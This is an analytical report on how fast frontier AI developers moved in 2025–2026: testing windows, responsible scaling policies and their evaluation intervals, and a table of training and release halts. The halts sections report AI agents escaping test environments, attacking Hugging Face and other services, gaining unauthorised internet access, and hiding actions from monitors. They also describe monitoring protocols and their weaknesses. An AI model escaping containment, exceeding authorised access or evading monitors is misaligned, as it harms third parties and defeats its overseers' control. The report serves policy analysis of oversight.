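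The six months for GPT-4 and the few days reported in 2025 cover different things. OpenAI's six months included retraining GPT-4 and building safeguards, while the testers in 2025 were describing how long they had to evaluate a model. The two periods can differ widely even for one model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it only to safety researchers who applied, as Fortune (2024) reported. It released the model in April 2025, days after the *Financial Times* story. That allowed almost four months for testing, but an individual evaluator might have received a version near the end, and OpenAI may have continued to train the model in the meantime.

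Automation is a reasonable way to save time on tests that a computer can score. It helps less with the kind of testing outside experts did on GPT-4, which was largely probing the model by hand. It also helps less once models score near the top of the automated tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview did so on many of the company's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on human judgement.

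A former technical employee of OpenAI also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, instead of the finished model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. GPT-4 had improved in relevant ways after ARC tested it, though OpenAI's answer may be true of recent models. Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos Preview for biological red-teaming and trials with human participants, because these took too long to run on the final version. It relied on automated tests to show that the two versions had comparable abilities.

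### Claude Mythos Preview and use before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its staff had been using it for six weeks. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

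Anthropic regarded the one-day review as successful. It was enough to catch obvious faults, but Anthropic found subtler ones only after it had started using the model. Early versions took some troubling actions inside the company, and using the model revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's safety processes. Late in its evaluations, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

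Testing also showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The company said its scaling policy had not required these limits. It hoped to give defenders a head start and to learn about the model while it developed the next generation for general use. Nine days later, it released Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to everyone.

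People who knew only Anthropic's public models saw it move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and missed the larger step in between, Mythos Preview. That model at least had an announcement date. One of the Anthropic models that METR assessed that autumn had finished training in July and was still unavailable to the public when METR stopped collecting data at the end of October. The company had been able to use it for at least three months while the public could not.

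When exposure begins depends on the danger. Criminals can misuse a model once they can buy access to it or steal it. The risk that a model might act against its developer begins when staff first let it write code or operate internal systems, which may be more sensitive than anything a customer would connect to it. Public release dates therefore approximate when exposure to misuse begins, but are a poor guide to when the developer's own exposure began. A plan for small steps that counts the months between public launches could miss the period when an untested model had the most access to its developer's systems.

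### From years to weeks

Since GPT-2, the time between OpenAI's whole-numbered generations has ranged from almost three years to, most recently, 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The pace of releases between generations has changed much more. For a year after GPT-4, OpenAI released nothing that clearly surpassed it, but in early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro all set records on Epoch AI's index within eleven weeks.

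November 2026 was busier still. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled its dates from the companies' own announcements, lists eight models in ten days:

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | General |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Mainly organisations that Anthropic has verified |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | General, after a preview for cyber defenders in late October |
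| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | General, with a free tier |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | General |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Paying customers, with tighter cybersecurity safeguards |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | General |

The eight releases represent fewer than eight steps in ability, because Hydrogen, Neon and Sol are mainly faster or cheaper alternatives to a stronger model, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even so, the lead was changing quickly. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 65.

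Companies still stage releases, but in a different way. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 model and released the smaller ones. By late 2026, companies were releasing their strongest models widely with safeguards and reserving less restricted versions for vetted customers. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, only to approved customers. This controls who can misuse a model without a long wait before general release. It offers little protection against a model that misbehaves on its own, because vetted users receive the version with fewer safeguards.

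### What set the pace

Commercial timing explains the release dates better than the needs of safety research. OpenAI unveiled o3 on the last of twelve days of product announcements before Christmas, and it launched GPT-5 under market pressure. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* presents the 2025 cuts to testing as a way to stay ahead of rivals. It also notes that Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, left after complaining that products were taking priority over safety.

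More recently, three rival companies released flagship models within nine days in November, which would be a considerable coincidence if each had simply launched when its safety work was complete. Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra. The companies were therefore responding to each other on price, and probably on timing too, but this does not show that any of them skipped a test to meet a date.

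OpenAI's case for frequent release is that people learn things from a deployed model that they would not discover in a laboratory. For example, OpenAI taught GPT-4 when to refuse requests using material drawn mostly from real use of earlier models, with users' consent. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts on open questions, and 29 points higher when it had to answer only from a given text. After release, software engineer Shane Jones found that GPT-4 would sometimes help generate images from requests in Morse code that it refused in English, a method OpenAI's testers might never have tried.

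These lessons concern common mistakes and misuse, which large numbers of users are likely to find. Users are less likely to discover that a model is hiding an ability or behaving differently when it has more power, and these are the failures that most worry critics of small steps. Also, if research on a model's social effects takes months, much of it will appear after the model has been replaced. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after GPT-5's launch. Outside researchers who rely on the API would then be unable to repeat or extend their tests.

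A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, gives a rough idea of whether developers can apply lessons from one release to the next. TecAdmin gives a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which left six months for the rest of training, testing of the finished model and launch preparations before its release on 17 November. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after its training had officially ended.

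GPT-6.2's cutoff also falls more than three months before GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in September, so public use of GPT-6 Astra came too late to influence which text OpenAI collected for GPT-6.2. That use could still have affected post-training, as ChatGPT's users affected GPT-4. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a further-trained version of the same base model, most of the change between the two came from post-training, and OpenAI had about eleven weeks to use what it learned from customers. If it came from a new pretraining run, OpenAI had probably committed to that run before the public had used GPT-6 Astra.

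## Written rules on how large a step may be before a new evaluation

In 2023 and 2024, three developers wrote rules about how much a model could grow before it had to be tested again. They measured growth in effective compute, the computing power that older methods would have needed for the same result. These rules are the closest the industry has come to defining a small step. Anthropic's are the best documented, but the company has since dropped its numerical threshold.

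### Intervals of two, four and six times

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. The tests were for abilities at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), at which a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its latest model, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to cause a catastrophe. It made the promise because it did not know how much more scaling it would take to reach ASL-3 and saw a real risk that the next generation would get there. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training on top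 of a base model.

Anthropic paired its fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold buffer. It meant the tests to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the next danger level. If a model passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of that level by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising in a draft framework of December 2023 to test its frontier models at every twofold rise in effective compute during training runs (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of the draft, OpenAI would fine-tune each model for dangerous tasks and then test it with and without its safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed in its May 2024 framework to test after every sixfold rise.

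The table shows how many intervals fit into a generation. The hundredfold column uses the traditional step in raw compute and leaves out improvements in methods. The next column uses the central estimate of the step in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is 1,500-fold. The last column is based on an assumed growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year, the product of Anthropic's estimates of 4.2-fold from larger runs and 2.8-fold from better algorithms.

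| Interval | Developer | Intervals in a hundredfold step | Intervals from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Months per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI | 6.6 | 10.6 | 3 |
| Fourfold | Anthropic | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Sixfold | Google DeepMind | 2.6 | 4.1 | 9 |

The rules are based on effective compute, so the GPT-4 column is the better guide to what they would have required. In the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, Anthropic's fourfold threshold would have triggered about five tests, and OpenAI's rule ten or eleven. At 12-fold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months, so Anthropic's three-month deadline would usually have come first.

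### What a developer had to do at each interval

These rules required a company to test at each interval but did not limit how far it could scale. Training could continue unless the model had reached a danger level for which the company lacked safeguards.

Tests during a run also come closer together at the start. Suppose a developer trains a model at a steady pace for 95 days, about as long as GPT-4's run, and the finished model has 100 times the effective compute of the last one tested. The run passes the old model's level on the first day, four times that level on day 4, 16 times on day 15 and 64 times on day 61. Anthropic later set a target of finishing its tests and reaching a decision within about a month. If testing the day-15 version took a month, the run would by then have reached 48 times the old level, three times the compute of the version tested. Testers would also still be working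 on the fourfold version when the run passed 16 times the old level.

Developers can study each step before taking the next only if they pause training while they test. If training continues, the number of snapshots they examine depends on the evaluation interval, and the time they have depends on the training schedule. Snapshots are also awkward to test because a model partway through pretraining needs some fine-tuning before it reliably follows instructions or uses tools. Anthropic required at least that much fine-tuning before a full assessment.

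The conditions for stopping were narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, biological, chemical and similar weapons, persuasion, and autonomy. With its safeguards on, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further. One way to score critical on autonomy was to do AI research without human involvement, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in compute efficiency. Such a model could by itself produce a gain large enough to require a new evaluation. OpenAI expected abilities in different fields to improve at different rates, so a rise in any one area was enough to trigger its commitments.

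Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would monitor the next model during pretraining and pause once it was as capable as the one that needed protecting. Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards for public release were unfinished. If a model had only just stayed below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase. This option, used at the officer's discretion, was the closest the policy came to capping the size of a step.

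### Anthropic's first year and the move to six months

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the three-month interval with a six-month one and kept the fourfold interval. It called a model that had crossed either threshold "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the officer asked for it. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test frequently when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

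Anthropic made the change after reviewing its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from that review on its policy page:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
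- In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing buffer matters much more than the three days, because the fourfold interval is safe only if the next danger level is more than fourfold away. Anthropic said that its methods could not predict such distances with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates, which it thought acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Its new policy dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal forecasts, because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise buffer. A developer can therefore say that a model passed its tests, but not how many more steps would be safe.

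Outside readers disputed parts of this account. One argued that the old policy had been clear about the autonomy tasks. He said it set a threshold for ASL-3, and that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus wrongly treated that threshold as an early warning. He accepted that the model had not crossed it. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, because Anthropic had written in the same report that it expected to have substantially under-elicited the model's abilities.

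The critic thought six months was acceptable in 2024 but would be too long once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. He also noted that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either line had been crossed, and suggested that it commit to a full assessment at least every six months. A reader in a separate discussion objected that the decision now rested with the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models. She withdrew part of her criticism after another reader pointed out that the old policy had not fixed its tests in advance either.

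Anthropic's own list of lapses is the only detailed evidence of how well it complied with its 2023 rules. Earlier in 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared the policy with British government guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. They thought its monitoring during training was fairly strong and wanted other companies to copy its commitment to pause. They also recommended that, from ASL-3 onwards, outside auditors verify individual test results as well as the testing methods. In October 2024 Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

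There is also little evidence of tests during training. Unfinished versions of GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview were tested, but this does not show that tests took place at fixed multiples of compute, and OpenAI had not yet written its rule when ARC tested GPT-4.

### Why outsiders cannot check a fourfold step

To check whether a company has kept to a fourfold interval, an outsider would need to know the training compute of both models and how much the methods improved between them, and companies publish neither. Suppose a new model appears six months after the last one and uses twice the raw compute. If algorithms improve between twofold and fivefold a year, effective compute has grown by a factor of 2.8 to 4.5, so a test may or may not be due. If the twofold figure is an estimate that could be off by a factor of 2.2 either way, the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark method, the range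 widens to between 1.3 and 10.

A company knows its own compute, but it must choose how to measure the resulting improvement. Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute. It planned to track this on a weighted mix of data related to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Anthropic did not publish the weights, and changing them could move a model across the fourfold line.

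A public index could replace the private mix. At Ho and colleagues' rate of about 9 index points per tenfold rise in compute, a fourfold rise, or one interval, is worth about 5.4 points. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then span about four and a half intervals, and the 5.9 points Anthropic gained in the 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would span about one. But the index's error for a single model can be most of an interval, and a general score can miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill, such as writing exploits.

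Post-training fits the metric even less well. Anthropic's definition covered only improvements in the pretrained model, and it counted later gains in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. Yet in the same document, Anthropic included post-training in the figure it used to define a much higher danger threshold, a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. It estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 from larger runs, 2.8 from algorithms and 3 from post-training, and labelled the last number an informal estimate. At 3-fold a year, six months of post-training is worth only about a 1.7-fold rise, so the six-month limit looks cautious.

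The step from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o1-preview probably added too little raw compute to reach even OpenAI's twofold interval. But if the new techniques were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimated, the step covered more than three of those intervals. Anthropic's six-month limit would not have triggered a new evaluation either, because o1-preview came only four months after GPT-4o. In practice OpenAI would test a new flagship model before release whatever the rule, but the rule was meant to catch dangerous abilities before a developer had decided to release anything.

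### From intervals to reports, and the end of the pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet its own safety standards. It defined scaling broadly, to include better algorithms as well as more compute. Over the next two and a half years it widened the exceptions:

| Version | Commitment | Exception |
|---|---|---|
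| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in set situations that depend on competitors | No general commitment left to need one |

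Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic described this as a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

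The argument is strongest if rivals would ignore a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that it gave up the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. A commitment that depends on what rivals do gives them less reason to commit themselves, since each company can wait for evidence that the others are being careful. Anthropic hoped to persuade its rivals through example, technical work and lobbying for regulation.

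Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The first condition is hard to meet because rivals now release flagship models within days of one another, and the second because companies rarely publish enough about their precautions. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic made clear that it could also pause in other circumstances.

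The same rewrite removed the fourfold interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The 30 days start when the company makes its decision, not when staff start using the model.

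Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use. The shared date is no evidence about motive, but Anthropic's last numerical definition of a step lapsed just as staff began using the model that made its largest recent step. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, six months between reports allows about 1.3 of the old fourfold intervals in effective compute, so the new schedule is not much looser than the old rule. It would become looser if progress sped up, because a fixed period would then cover a larger step, whereas the old rule would have required tests sooner.

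Some of the replacement goals are easier to meet than the old rules. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public targets that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. In April Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It then set more detailed goals for the projects.

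### OpenAI's revision and the sixfold rule

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of risk instead of four. It also drops the low and medium levels, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He conceded that every new model would score at least medium, but argued that the lower levels had helped people judge how far apart models were. With only high and critical left, two models can differ a great deal and receive the same result.

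OpenAI also added an exception for competition. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception resembles the one in Anthropic's version 2.0 but has more conditions.

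OpenAI seems to have dropped its twofold interval, and Google DeepMind its sixfold interval, in revisions made in 2025. The evidence for this is weaker than for Anthropic, whose change log records its main deletions and usually the reasons for them.

### What the remaining thresholds depend on

Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on one threshold, for AI that automates AI research, because only a model that crosses it counts as highly capable. In February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

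Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be the cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. If baseline progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81, because two years' growth would fit into one. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

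The same version narrowed the test. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering any promise to delay.

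METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too uncertain to show which side of this threshold the company is on. The company's Risk Reports therefore matter more than its old testing schedule did. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, asks for one. If Anthropic judges that a model has not crossed the threshold, no one outside has to check that judgement unless the trust asks for a review.

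## Halts in training and release, and what caused them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out and six months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the developers did not agree to one quickly.

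No leading laboratory announced a pause. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company may therefore have kept to the letter's terms for a while, but only because its schedule already matched them. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini's largest version used more compute than GPT-4. Musk launched xAI the same year.

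The best-documented delays before 2026 affected releases, not training. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research for most of a year. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic released the model once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI spent six months testing and retraining GPT-4 before releasing it. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to run more safety tests, and released it in August.

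### Ten halts in 2026

In 2026 developers began to stop training and internal use as well. The table lists the halts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | Length and ending | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, on work where they could run code or reach the internet | Restarted one workload at a time | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
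| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Intrusions by three models during testing |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet new security standards | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Possible critical hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; resumed under tighter controls | The attack and the Astra finding |
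| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Unmet safety criteria |
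| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher safety standard; no incident |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Time to study the model |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse needed |

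### OpenAI's August halts

In mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services but doesn't name them. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later opened a more limited route for running code and assessed each workload before letting it restart.

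On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then its next major model, had critical cybersecurity capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work on the model as a result. The framework required stronger safeguards before that work could continue, so this is one of the few cases where a developer's written rule led to a halt.

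OpenAI disclosed the two larger halts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and cited the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as background. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller training runs and tests to see how the models behaved. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

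OpenAI stressed that its measures were part of a general tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But Mia Glaese, who leads research at OpenAI, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports. OpenAI began the pauses only after the attack, and most of the new measures concerned containment, which supports Glaese's account.

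OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code more strongly, restrict network access and extend monitoring. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) points out a known weakness in the approach. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

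OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. A large run could hardly have contributed to that release in six days, so OpenAI probably intended the run for a later model.

### OpenAI's September stop

On 20 September, just over three weeks after that restart, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, so the August measures had evidently not been enough. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

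To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the stop began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

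The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

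### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), OpenAI confirmed the postponement in a document on 18 November and said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria.

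This is the clearest case in 2026 of a release being stopped by a test of a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. It did not slow OpenAI's releases much, as the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day before it published the document. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model. This matters because, if OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 until it passed the same tests, it may have fixed the problem or only taught the model to behave well on those tests.

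### Anthropic's suspended tests and delayed training

Anthropic revealed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. According to Exame, the company said in November that it had tightened its rules, including by temporarily suspending some tests with internet access.

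In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, particularly better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic was under no obligation to wait, because in February it had dropped its general pledge to pause.

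Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period for newly trained models that advance the frontier. During that period, staff may use the model for safety work but not to make later models more capable. Amodei said the period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In February, Anthropic had held Claude Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for a single day.

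Along with the delay, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news post hostile to the plan. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. That pause had affected users little by the time of the announcement, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

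### Planned study or reaction

Seven of the ten halts in the table followed an incident or a worrying test result. Anthropic planned the other three, its November measures, without a single triggering event, and the 14-day wait is the only one that sets aside time for study after every frontier model. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, however, so the company had recent reasons to raise its standards.

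A halt after a failure can still serve the purpose of small steps if people learn from the failure. But during most of the halts, OpenAI worked on containing and monitoring its models rather than on why its agents had tried to get out. Containment has to keep improving as models get better at hacking, while an understanding of why agents try to get out might carry over to the next generation. The hold on OpenAI's largest run was closer to what supporters of small steps want, because the company first trained smaller models and examined their behaviour.

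The halts were also short compared with the time research takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, OpenAI's September stop and Anthropic's six-week delay combined.

Outsiders have offered less flattering explanations. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, suggests that the laboratories might be trying to shut out smaller competitors, cutting costs before selling shares to the public, or running out of computing power. OpenAI was short of capacity. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But the incident and the repairs, unlike a chip shortage, explain why OpenAI stopped work on 20 September and restarted it 11 days later.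 Siegler also thought the laboratories might simply have disliked what they were seeing.

### Changes to the size of the next step

Most of these halts delayed a step without changing its size. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier advances about half a point in 11 days and 1.7 points in six weeks. The six-week gain is nearly as large as the typical gap between one leading model and the next, while the 11-day gain is well within the index's margin of error.

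A delay can make the next step larger. If compute for the largest runs keeps growing about 4.6-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can be about 20 per cent larger than originally planned. This is a small version of the compute overhang that OpenAI warned about in 2023. Anthropic could avoid it by keeping the run at its November size. Moving 100 people out of capabilities research could also make the step smaller, by slowing the search for better methods. Anthropic can still improve its existing models through post-training while pretraining is delayed.

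Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, a larger step than they would have taken with a release in between. OpenAI's staff had already worked with GPT-6.1, so their steps were as small as before. Holding back a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it also removes a stage from which outsiders could have learned. Anthropic's open-ended pause on general releases will have the same effect if the company keeps training and using new models internally.

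The 14-day wait is designed to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's latest models have arrived one to two months apart, so the wait takes up a quarter to a half of the interval. Staff can still use the previous model for research during the wait, so progress slows only by the extra help the new model would have given. But the wait does guarantee people two weeks to study a new model before it influences its successor.

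### Proposals to make waiting routine

Amodei wants Congress to turn the 14 days into a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. At Anthropic's current pace, the next model would often finish training before the wait ended. Each generation would then have to be built with help from models at least two generations older, which would considerably weaken the cycle of models helping to build their successors.

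The waiting period is one of five principles that he proposes for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a model and using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test models, with the power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
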